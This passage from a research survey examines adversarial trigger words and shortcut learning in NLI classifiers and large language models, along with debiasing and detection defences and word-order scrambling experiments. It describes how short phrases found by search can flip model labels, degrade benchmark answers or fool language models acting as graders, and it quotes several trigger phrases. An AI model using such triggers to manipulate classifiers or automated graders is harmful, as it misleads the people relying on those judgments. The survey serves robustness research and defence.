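| giving less weight to examples the limited model gets right | 75.44 | 82.74 |
| product of experts | 76.27 | 81.32 |
| product with an adjustable share for the limited model | 76.77 | 77.65 |
| ordinary, with random symbols in training | 78.94 | 78.94 |

Multiplying the two models' probabilities recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost to the planted symbol. This method assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the example. When Clark and colleagues broke this assumption, the main model overcorrected, giving the label indicated by the symbol 22.5% instead of the correct 33%. They fixed this by having the main model learn how much weight to give the limited model's predictions. The version in the fourth row also has a penalty to keep the limited model in use. They tuned that penalty on the test data, so the version's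 scores are somewhat inflated.

This test favoured the method, because the researchers specified exactly where the cue was. In a harder test, He and colleagues put a label's name and "and" in front of each SNLI hypothesis, and used an ordinary hypothesis-only classifier as the limited model. When the name revealed the correct label in 90% of training examples, the accuracy of ordinary models fell by about 20 points, while that of models trained with the new method fell by at most about 5.

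#### Gains and costs on real tests

The gains on other tests vary widely. On the word-overlap test HANS, Clark and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 1.3 points. The simpler method of giving less weight to easy examples reached 69.2% on HANS.

He and colleagues also tried the ending "and false is not true", which is the closest anyone has come to attacking such models with a trigger. The table shows F1 on entailed pairs. The limited model in the third column receives only the hypothesis, and the one in the last column receives both sentences without their word order.

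| Main model | Ordinary training | Discounting the hypothesis-only model | Discounting the word-collection model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 2.4 | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 17.4 | 11.8 | 28.4 |
| ESIM | 12.0 | 22.8 | 32.7 |

All of these scores are poor. The best came from discounting the word-collection model, which also cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on SNLI from 85.3% to 62.6%. Discounting the hypothesis-only model lowered each main model's SNLI accuracy by less than two points, but did little against the added ending.

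Yet in Liu et al.'s experiment, 100 examples with the same ending restored most of ESIM's accuracy. Discounting the learned link between negation and contradiction should have helped more if that link were the main cause of the failure. He et al. suspect that the odd phrase also disturbs the models in other ways, which is close to the sceptic's explanation.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, weighted each training example by roughly one divided by the probability of its gold label given the hypothesis alone. An entailed pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody" might count dozens of times as much as a contradictory one. One setting brought a hypothesis-only model's accuracy close to chance. With this shortcut removed, the full model's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on "easy" SNLI examples and rose only from 73.8%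 to 75.4% on "hard" ones.

Retraining with a limited model can only discount the patterns that model captures. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that methods aimed at one adversarial dataset may lower performance on others. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak learner as the limited model, which picks up shortcuts from the data without anyone having to choose them in advance.

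More recent evidence is limited. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, reweighted SNLI examples when training the small ELECTRA model. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45%. That fall is hard to interpret because a perfect model's agreement rate would equal the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, which the paper gives as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The retrained model still had trouble with negation.

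None of these studies ran a trigger search on the debiased model, and no one appears to have published such a test since, though it would take little compute.

### Catching triggers instead of removing them

A defender can also leave the weakness in place and try to detect attacks that exploit it. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, do this by planting their own triggers, called trapdoors. For each target label, DARCY picks a few words, adds them to some training examples with other labels, and trains the classifier to give those examples the target label. An attacker's gradient search then tends to settle on the trapdoors or on words close to them, because they lower the loss so effectively. A second network checks the classifier's last layer and flags inputs that produce the pattern typical of a trapdoor.

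Le and colleagues tested DARCY on film reviews, news and a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, but not on NLI. Five trapdoors per label caught 85% to 100% of attacks on a recurrent network and on BERT when the attacker avoided the 20 best candidates at each step. The false alarm rate was mostly below 7%. A single trapdoor was much less reliable, and on one set of film reviews it caught only 1.6% of attacks on BERT.

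Le and colleagues compared DARCY with a simpler defence, in which the defender attacks the classifier several times and trains a detector on the triggers found. The simpler defence worked about as well as DARCY against an unsuspecting attacker, except on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They think that dataset has too many artefacts for repeated attacks to find them all. If they are right, this would also help explain why 100 rounds of retraining on the same dataset still left the classifier open to attack.

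Detection dropped sharply when the attacker could use the detector during the search. DARCY also depends on the attacker running a search on the protected model or a close copy. An attacker who picks "tv" from SNLI's word counts, or finds "nobody" on ESIM and uses it against ELECTRA, may never encounter a trapdoor.

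## Whether large language models have triggers too

The models fooled by the trigger word "nobody" were small, and each was trained on one labelled dataset. Large language models learn from far more varied text and can do NLI without any training on SNLI, so the habits of SNLI's writers should affect them much less. They may still have triggers if the data view is right, but those triggers should reflect patterns in their own training text. If the learner view is right, more varied text won't be enough to remove the weakness.

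### Triggers found before the task

A prompt-based classifier labels text by filling in a blank. To classify a film review, a developer adds a phrase such as "It was a ... movie" to the review and has the model predict the missing word, with "good" counting as positive and "bad" as negative. The model already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so a few labelled examples are enough to adapt it.

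In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in RoBERTa-large before adapting it to any task. They took sentences from Wikipedia, blanked out a word in each and looked for phrases that made the model less likely to predict that word. The search used the same gradient estimate as the SNLI attack. They then trained classifiers for six tasks, including film reviews, fake news and hate speech, mostly with 16 examples per label, and inserted the triggers they had already found.

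The table averages their results over the six tasks. Each figure is the share of correctly classified examples whose label changed with at least one of three five-token phrases.

| Classifier | Random phrases (%) | Searched phrases (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-based, RoBERTa | 18 | 50 |
| Prompt-based, BERT, with phrases found on RoBERTa | not tested | 41 |
| Conventionally fine-tuned, RoBERTa | 7 | 9 |

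Three attempts per example make the success rates look high, but the random phrases had three attempts too. The results also varied widely with the wording around the blank.

The people who wrote the task datasets can't have caused these triggers, because the search used none of their examples and the same phrases worked on unrelated tasks. The search needed only the pretrained model, while *MINIMAL*, which had also found triggers without data, needed the finished classifier.

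The data view may still hold in a wider form, with the pretraining text as the source of the triggers. Many of the triggers look like leftovers from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send", and Xu and colleagues think badly cleaned web text taught the model false associations. They inferred this from how the triggers look and didn't count the phrases in the training text, so their evidence is much weaker than the word counts for "nobody".

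Training on the task can also weaken such triggers, which became less effective as the number of labelled examples grew. A similar search aimed at conventional classifiers found phrases that did little better than random ones. The "nobody" trigger, by contrast, seems to come from training, since models learn to link the word with contradiction from the labelled data.

These triggers also have no target label. The search only made the right word less likely, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The success rate was 63% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 44% on IMDb film reviews. A phrase that sent every review to one label would flip only about half of them, so the Treebank triggers probably didn't all push reviews toward the same label. None of the six tasks was NLI.

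### One phrase for nine benchmarks

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a test of four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, EndoUT, searches for a phrase that makes a model less likely to start its reply with the token it would otherwise have chosen. They compared candidate phrases on general instructions, picked one for each model, and added it unchanged to the end of every question in nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, commonsense reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions, and the search did not use their scores.

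Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and they fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Three annotators sorted 250 failures from each model by type.

| Model | Average change in score (points) | Most common type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −66.5 | reply collapses to something very short (88.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.5 | wrong answer in the proper form (61.2%) |
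| Mistral-7B | −27.9 | long reply that leaves the task (96.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −45.9 | reply in an unusable format (62.8%) |

The phrases are universal in that each works across unrelated requests, but they don't push a model towards one fixed answer as "nobody" does. Llama was the only model whose failures were mostly ordinary wrong answers. The phrases are also specific to each model, and Wu and colleagues report no test of one model's phrase on another, so their results can't show whether the models share a weakness, as the SNLI models did with "nobody".

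Each model has many such phrases. All 20 top-ranked candidates for each model lowered its average score. When the researchers used other language models to propose the phrases, every search again found one that lowered scores, but the average loss ranged from 1.1 to 47.7 points. If a search finds only weak phrases, that may therefore be due more to the search than to the model.

#### Why the older method had almost no effect

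Wu and colleagues also ran the 2019 search on these models, and its triggers raised the average score by only 0.4 points. The comparison doesn't show that modern language models are immune to the older kind of trigger.

The 2019 search needs a target, such as a label or a piece of text for the model to produce. Wu and colleagues ran every method with what they call its "native objective", but they don't name the target they used for this search. If it was a piece of text, as in the earlier attack on GPT-2, the search wasn't selecting for phrases that spoil answers to maths questions. EndoUT didn't target benchmark scores either, but its objective was to disturb the start of a reply, which is much closer to disturbing the answer.

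Position explains at most part of the difference. The 2019 triggers went in front of the request, and EndoUT phrases found for that position still lowered scores by 25.1 points. The average of +0.4 also includes a fall of 4.5 points on the maths benchmark GSM8K and a rise of 5.3 on TruthfulQA.

But the mismatch of aims doesn't fully explain the result. GCG, another method in the comparison, was designed to make models answer harmful requests, yet its phrases lowered scores by 24.3 points. A fair test of the older method would give it a fixed target label, such as "contradiction", and count how often the four models chose that label for NLI pairs with a different gold label.

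#### Could the models be following instructions?

A sceptic could ask whether adding "nobody" changes the correct label. With an instruction-tuned model, the added phrase might also be an instruction. If the phrase added to Qwen's prompt was an instruction to reply in one word, its short replies would not be errors.

Hand-written instructions about length, format, caution and distraction lowered scores by 12.1 points on average, and by 34.3 points on GSM8K, when the researchers chose the most harmful one for each benchmark. EndoUT's phrases lowered scores considerably more, but Wu and colleagues plan to share them only with vetted researchers, so other readers can't judge what instructions the phrases contain. The comparisons also lack a control with random words of the same length.

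### Models that choose from a list

Jev, a commercial language model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, provides a closer parallel to "nobody". Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, found that one short phrase per dataset changed Jev's answers on 43% of new documents. They also found that a single phrase changed 90% to 100% of its answers in five other datasets. Those datasets asked different questions, so word counts from any one of them are a poor explanation of the phrase's effect.

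Grading is another task with a fixed set of answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some language models used as graders accept answers that have no content. The rate ranges from almost zero to about 80%, depending on the model.

### Words that sway language models in NLI

Language models can also rely on the wrong words in NLI when nobody has searched for a trigger. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of sentences that mention the same people or things. They replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise should no longer entail the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". In a manual check, about 10% of the altered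 premises still entailed their hypotheses.

The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had separately judged the hypothesis to be true. They seemed to be recalling the hypothesis as a fact instead of checking it against the premise. Names were important to this recall. When the researchers swapped the original names for other common names of the same type, GPT-3.5 recognised only 55.3% of the true entailments, down from 92.3%. The swap did not change the right answers, so GPT-3.5 was over-sensitive to words that have no bearing on the inference.

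A second bias involved word frequency. With the names hidden, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. This bias often leads to the right answer because rarer words tend to be more specific. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run" and entails it.

LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so McKenna and colleagues attribute both habits to that stage. This again supports the wider data view, that the habits come from what people usually write about rather than from the tricks of annotators who had to write false sentences quickly.

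#### True clauses with and without a negation

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closer to a trigger test. They added a true but irrelevant clause with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of 3,000 MultiNLI hypotheses. The clause doesn't change the correct label. In another test, they added a harmless clause such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis.

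The table gives accuracy for five of their eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | One clause with a negation (%) | Five clauses without a negation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
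| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 |

The last column is roughly the control that the similar experiment on ELECTRA lacked. If strange text alone caused the errors, five harmless clauses should lower accuracy more than one negated clause. They lowered GPT-4's accuracy much less, and GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often after the negated clause, so the negation itself evidently mattered. For each of the other seven models, accuracy differed by no more than four points between the two conditions, so most of the lost accuracy could come from irrelevant text of any kind. The control is imperfect because some of the harmless clauses were added to the premise.

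Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the damage but didn't remove it. GPT-4 then scored 58.3% with the negated clause, compared with 81.3% on unaltered pairs. Adding worked examples raised the score with the negated clause to 67.3%.

GPT-4 was much less vulnerable to word overlap, the other well-known cue in NLI. A model that only matches words would answer that "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" entails "The actor encouraged the lawyer", but GPT-4 avoided this error on every pair of this type. The results show that the first large language models inherited some word-level weaknesses, but all of these models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

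### Tests from 2026

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and closed models on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models repeated the answer to the question without "not", which here is "Madrid". This is over-stability, meaning that "not" affected the answers too little, whereas negation had affected GPT-4's answers too much in the NLI test.

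*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on the internals of open-weight models. These models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation does make "bird" less likely, so some part of the network handles it correctly, but certain attention modules have a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Switching off some of those modules largely restored the correct preference. The paper traces the bias to pretraining.

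One could describe the "bird" error equally well as too much attention to "fly" or neglect of "cannot". The learner view is therefore too simple if it says only that models overreact to negation. In all these tests, models fail to combine words, and which word has too much influence depends on the task.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) is the most recent test on NLI itself. It covered eight language models, including Grok 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and the older GPT-4o. Such models may have seen MultiNLI during pretraining, so the researchers built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding known giveaways such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the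 intended labels, and the researchers kept only pairs on which every label matched. This left 168 pairs in the MultiNLI style and 148 in the style without giveaways.

The researchers then removed the nouns from the pairs, which left giveaways such as "not" in place. All eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. Removing the function words, which include many of the giveaways, reversed this advantage. Memory of the benchmark can't explain the pattern, because the pairs were new.

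The result is good evidence that current language models can use the same kind of cue as SNLI classifiers, even without training on the task. Proebsting and Poliak found that language models leave more obvious giveaway words than crowd workers do, so the result may overstate how strong the cue is in human-written data. It also doesn't show that one added word can outweigh a clear premise, since a model given only half of its input may reasonably rely on whatever cues remain.

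Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found an effect that could be mistaken for a trigger. When nouns were removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs, compared with 52% for intact text. Muse Glimmer 30B gave one answer to at least 96% of the pairs in three datasets. Damaged text can thus push a language model towards a single label without any added word. An experimenter who put "nobody" in front of a hypothesis and saw "contradiction" every time would need to check whether a random word had the same effect.

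No one appears to have published a search for NLI triggers on any of the leading models of late 2026. The eight models in the latest NLI test include no GPT-6, Claude or Gemini model.

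## What it means when accuracy survives changes to the words

A trigger attack changes a model's prediction by adding a word. In other experiments, researchers shuffle, delete or replace much of a sentence and the prediction stays the same. A model should keep its answer when a change preserves the meaning, and some changes leave a sentence with no right answer. This stability is therefore not always a sign that models ignore most of their input, although researchers often interpret it that way.

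### Three kinds of change

The premise "A dog bit a man in the park" entails the hypothesis "The dog bit the man." The table shows three ways to change that hypothesis.

| Changed hypothesis | Meaning | Right label | If the model still answers "entailment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | kept | entailment | The model is right. |
| The man bit the dog. | reversed | not entailment | The model is over-stable. |
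| bit the man dog the | destroyed | none | The model has labelled something that has no label. |

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, drew the same distinctions and studied changes that destroy a text's meaning. In their view, a reliable model should label such text at random, with low confidence.

"Bit the man dog the" can be rearranged into "the dog bit the man" or "the man bit the dog". A reader forced to choose would probably pick the first, because dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs. Choosing the more plausible order would be right for most sentences people write. A model may therefore keep its answer on scrambled text because it never used the word order (indifference), or because it worked out the likely order from the words (recovery). Most scrambling experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

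### Shuffled, sorted and shortened sentences

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on several datasets and altered the test examples. They then measured agreement, the share of examples on which the model's prediction stayed the same. For natural language inference (NLI), they altered only one of the two sentences.

| Change | MultiNLI (%) | SNLI (%) | Film reviews (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
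| words shuffled, with no original neighbours kept | 79.4 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| words sorted alphabetically | 79.1 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| word order reversed | 76.9 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| least important half of the words deleted | 69.4 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| least important half replaced with random words | 63.0 | 51.9 | 78.1 |
| agreement expected by chance | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The model's confidence also stayed high, with its chosen label receiving an average probability of 94.6% on the altered MultiNLI examples, compared with 98.3% on the originals. Crowd workers judged about 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible.

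ESIM, a network that reads words in sequence and one of the models that "nobody" fooled, was no better. Its average agreement on MultiNLI was 73.5%, slightly higher than RoBERTa's 71.7%. Evidently, a model that can use word order won't necessarily rely on it.

A model can easily beat chance on shuffled examples, because shuffling keeps every word and some words are strong clues to the label. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis and use little information about word order label about two-thirds of SNLI correctly. Gupta and colleagues also trained models only on shuffled examples and tested them on normal ones. On MultiNLI, these models reached at least 97% of the ordinary model's accuracy. Models can therefore learn to predict most of the dataset's labels without training on any well-formed examples.

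People did much worse than the models on altered text. Crowd workers who tried to reconstruct the altered NLI examples labeled 35% of them correctly, compared with 77% of the originals. But the 35% is a poor guide to how well people handle shuffled sentences, because it covers nine kinds of change in equal numbers. Two of them replace one sentence with material copied from the other, so no reader could reconstruct the original.

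### Why "some order works" is a weak test

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested a large RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. They made 100 scrambled versions of each test example, moving every word in both sentences out of its original position. For 98.7% of the examples, the model gave the gold label to at least one of the 100 versions. Its accuracy on the original examples was 90.6%.

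A model that guessed at random would do even better on this measure. It would miss the gold label 100 times in a row with probability $(2/3)^{100}$, which is about two in a billion billion. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the measure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows, and also report stricter measures. The table compares RoBERTa's results with those of two imaginary models, one that guesses at random and one that has RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy but ignores word order.

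| Measure | RoBERTa (%) | Random guessing (%) | Ignoring order (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| examples with at least one version labelled correctly | 98.7 | almost 100 | 90.6 |
| examples with more than a third of versions labelled correctly | 79.4 | about 48 | 90.6 |
| correct versions, if the model got the original right | 70.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| correct versions, if the model got the original wrong | 38.3 | 33.3 | 0 |

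RoBERTa falls between the two. It mislabelled 29% of the scrambled versions of pairs it had originally labelled correctly. A model that ignored word order would have mislabelled none of these, so order does affect RoBERTa's predictions. The last two rows together imply that it labels about two-thirds of all scrambled pairs correctly. That is more than 20 points below its accuracy on the original pairs, so it is an overstatement to say that its accuracy survives scrambling.

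The same model was much less stable on ANLI, a dataset built to be hard for such models. In ANLI's first part, it gave the gold label to only 39.2% of the scrambled versions of examples it had got right, which is close to chance. The words in ANLI may be weaker clues to the label, or many of the model's correct answers may have been lucky, since its accuracy on the unscrambled examples was only 45.6%.

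Sinha and colleagues also asked two NLI experts to label 200 scrambled pairs. One got 58.1% right and the other 37.8%. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers had selected pairs it got right. A fairer comparison uses the 100 pairs whose originals RoBERTa had also labelled correctly. On those, the better expert scored 64.9%, not far below the 70.7% RoBERTa scored in general on scrambled versions of examples it had originally got right. The two experts' scores on all 200 pairs differ by about 20 points, so two people are too few to establish how well humans do.

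### Swapping two nouns

Scrambling a sentence destroys its grammar along with its meaning. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) also tried swapping two nouns, which usually keeps the grammar intact, as when "the dog bit the man" becomes "the man bit the dog".

The experiments used six two-label tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and three models of the BERT family. Each model was tested only on examples it had labelled correctly, with equal numbers for each label, so accuracy before any change was 100% and chance was 50%.

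| Task | After shuffling the words (%) | After swapping two nouns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE: does the text entail the hypothesis? | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP: are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC: are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI: does the text answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

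The CoLA result shows that these networks can detect scrambling when the task requires it. After shuffling, the CoLA models classified almost every sentence as ungrammatical. That is correct even for the half that had been grammatical, but it scores only about 50% against the original labels. Training on the other five tasks did little to encourage this sensitivity.

RoBERTa makes a clear error on one QNLI example. The question "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" comes with a text that says when Phillips managed Apollo. Swapping "Phillips" and "Apollo" turns the question into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" RoBERTa still labeled the text as answering it, with 99% confidence.

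The last column counts correct answers as well as errors. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes whether the reviewer liked the film, so the 97.8% for SST-2 mostly reflects correct answers. In the tasks with two texts, half the examples have a negative label, and two unrelated questions usually remain unrelated after a swap. If QNLI models rightly kept all their negative answers, they kept about 89% of their positive ones. Some of those may also be right, but nobody relabelled the swapped sentences to check.

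Pham and colleagues also looked for what the models used instead of word order. In film reviews whose label stayed the same through five shuffles, the most influential word was often an opinion word. When that word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. For QNLI, they found 15 attention modules in RoBERTa that match similar words in the question and the text wherever those words appear. Switching them off cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, whereas switching off 15 random modules cut it only to 97.0%.

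### Essays that lose many words or gain three

Input reduction, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes words from an input one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The remaining words can be meaningless to a reader.

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) combined this kind of deletion with a trigger attack on the same models. They studied three systems that grade school essays: a memory network that compares each essay with stored graded ones, a model based on BERT, and SkipFlow. The essays answered eight exam questions.

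For the deletion test, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the words that contributed least to each score and removed those first. They could delete 40% of an essay's words while changing the memory network's score by less than 1%. One shortened essay begins "In the end patience rewards better than impatience." The BERT model kept 95% of its agreement with human graders when a quarter of the words were removed.

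The result depends heavily on which words are deleted. According to Singla and colleagues, an earlier study deleted a similar number of words from essays without this ranking, and the same memory network's scores fell by 20%. Removing the words that a model uses least is bound to produce some stability. This also applies to the test by Gupta and colleagues, who also removed the least important half. Such tests show that a model can do without certain words, but a comparison with random deletions is needed to tell how unusual that is.

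Shuffling the text also had little effect. When the researchers put the sentences of an essay in random order, scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT model, and about half of those changes were increases. Shuffling individual words gave similar results.

They then ran the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues on the same three models. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one exam question, by an average of half the scale. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered its score for 97% of the essays on another question, by an average of 30% of the scale.

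The published results cover the most successful cases on five questions. Depending on the question, three-word triggers aimed at higher scores raised the scores of 41% to 100% of essays, and those aimed at lower scores lowered 14% to 81%. Any increase or decrease counted, however small, so a rate near 50% is unimpressive. The results also lack a comparison with three random words.

Unlike most trigger experiments, this study had two experienced language-test raters compare original and altered essays and judge how the score should change. They agreed that shuffled and shortened essays deserved lower scores, and often commented that they couldn't understand them. They thought essays with trigger words deserved slightly lower scores. A system that raises an essay's score by half the scale when three stray words are added is therefore changing the score in the wrong direction.

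### How reliance on a few words produces both faults

A simple model shows how over-stability and over-sensitivity can come from the same cause. Suppose a classifier gives each word $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$, adds the weights up,

$$s=\sum_i w_i,$$

and answers "positive" if $s$ is above zero. A ten-word review contains one word with a weight of 3, one with a weight of 2 and eight with a weight of 0.05 each, so $s=5.4$.

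- **Shuffling** leaves $s$ at exactly 5.4, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.
- **Deleting the eight light words** lowers $s$ only to 5.0, although 80% of the text is gone.
- **Adding one word with a weight of −6** lowers $s$ to −0.6 and reverses the answer, although 91% of the new text is the old review.

Ignoring word order and relying on a few words are separate properties, though this classifier has both. If all ten words had a weight of 0.54, shuffling them would still change nothing, but deleting eight would remove 80% of the score. Deletion experiments can therefore test for over-attention, whereas scrambling experiments only test whether order matters.

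The essay study fits the uneven version. Removing the low-ranked words had little effect, while trigger words had about three times the attribution of the words in a normal essay. But RoBERTa's answers change on some scrambled sentences, so real networks don't simply add up the contributions of individual words.

The source of the heavy weights in the essay models is less clear. Singla and colleagues attribute them to words that occur unusually often with one grade, but they also report that the most harmful triggers have the lowest PMI with the grades they affect most. These claims are hard to reconcile, so the study only weakly supports the data view.

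### Do the tasks need word order?

In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) list three possible reasons why shuffling words does so little harm. The tasks may not require word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffling may preserve essential information about it. They add that none of these explanations has been widely validated.

The strongest evidence that the tasks seldom need word order comes from Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. They reasoned that the original order carries little extra information if it can be worked out from the words alone. Their method starts with the words of a sentence in random order. It cuts the sequence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It repeats this until many attempts in a row bring no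 improvement.

The researchers trained BERT on normal text and tested it on three versions of each dataset: the original, one with the words in random order, and one in which their method had put the scrambled words into the most probable order without access to the original. The last column shows how much of the lost performance this reordering recovered.

| Task | Original (%) | Random order (%) | Restored order (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
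| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100 |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 81 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47 |

A system given only an unordered collection of words can reach about 95% of BERT's normal accuracy on MultiNLI. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that trained models need word order but that the order carries little information. The fall to 65.5% with random order also confirms that BERT is quite sensitive to word order.

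Their method restores the most probable sentence, which isn't always the original. It turned a sentence saying that Mao Zedong's essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis into one saying that Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's. It would presumably also turn "the man bit the dog" into "the dog bit the man". The high scores therefore depend on test sets in which the likely order is usually correct. They are evidence about MultiNLI and similar datasets, and a dataset full of unlikely events could give a very different result.

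Pham and colleagues tested the same question by making a model more sensitive to word order. Before training RoBERTa on each task, they trained it to recognise sentences with two words swapped. On RTE, its accuracy on shuffled examples then fell from 80.8% to 64.0%, as they had hoped. If the tasks depended heavily on order, accuracy on normal text should have risen noticeably. It rose by one point on RTE and by 0.14 points or less on three other tasks, and fell slightly on film reviews.

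### Traces of order in shuffled text

Sinha and a different group of colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned and tested them on GLUE. These models did almost as well as one pretrained on normal text, which seemed to show that models don't need to learn word order.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that models pretrained on shuffled words had still learned something about word order. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal vectors for two words, which word came first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right about 81% of the time with the ordinary model, 65% to 72% with a model pretrained on shuffled words, and only 50% to 53% with a model that had no information about word positions.

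Part of the explanation is that the earlier researchers shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split the less common ones into pieces. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together in their normal order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves some words next to their original neighbours.

Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tests, including the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is, and in English the main clue to that is word order.

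| Test | Pretrained on normal text (%) | Pretrained on shuffled words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COPA (choosing a plausible cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns, with easy cues filtered out) | 62.9 | 55.7 |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 |

Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on GLUE but 8.1 points on six tests that are more sensitive to context, including the last four in the table. The GLUE results are therefore better evidence about GLUE than about language in general. But this study can't show whether an ordinary model recovers the order of a scrambled test sentence, because its models were pretrained on shuffled text.

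For each word in a scrambled sentence, Sinha and colleagues compared the parts of speech of its neighbours with those of its usual neighbours in the training data. The transformers gave the gold label more often when the two were similar, while the older networks showed no such pattern. The transformers may be partly reconstructing the sentence from what they learned about each word's usual surroundings. But the evidence is only a correlation, and scrambled sentences with more typical neighbours may simply be less unusual inputs for the models.

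### Telling recovery from indifference

The three sentences about the dog and the man show why scrambling alone can't establish whether a model relies on single words. The table gives the answers expected from each kind of model for the premise "A dog bit a man in the park".

| Hypothesis | Model indifferent to order | Model that recovers order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog bit the man. | entailment | entailment |
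| bit the man dog the | entailment | entailment |
| The man bit the dog. | entailment | not entailment |

Both models pass the scrambled test in the same way. They differ only on the last sentence, which is grammatical and has exactly the same words as the first but means something else. An intact sentence with reversed roles can therefore show whether a model recovers the original word order or ignores order. A person should confirm that the reversal changes the right label. A model that changes its answer on the reversed sentence but keeps it on the scrambled one is probably recovering the order. A model that keeps its answer on both isn't using order on that example.

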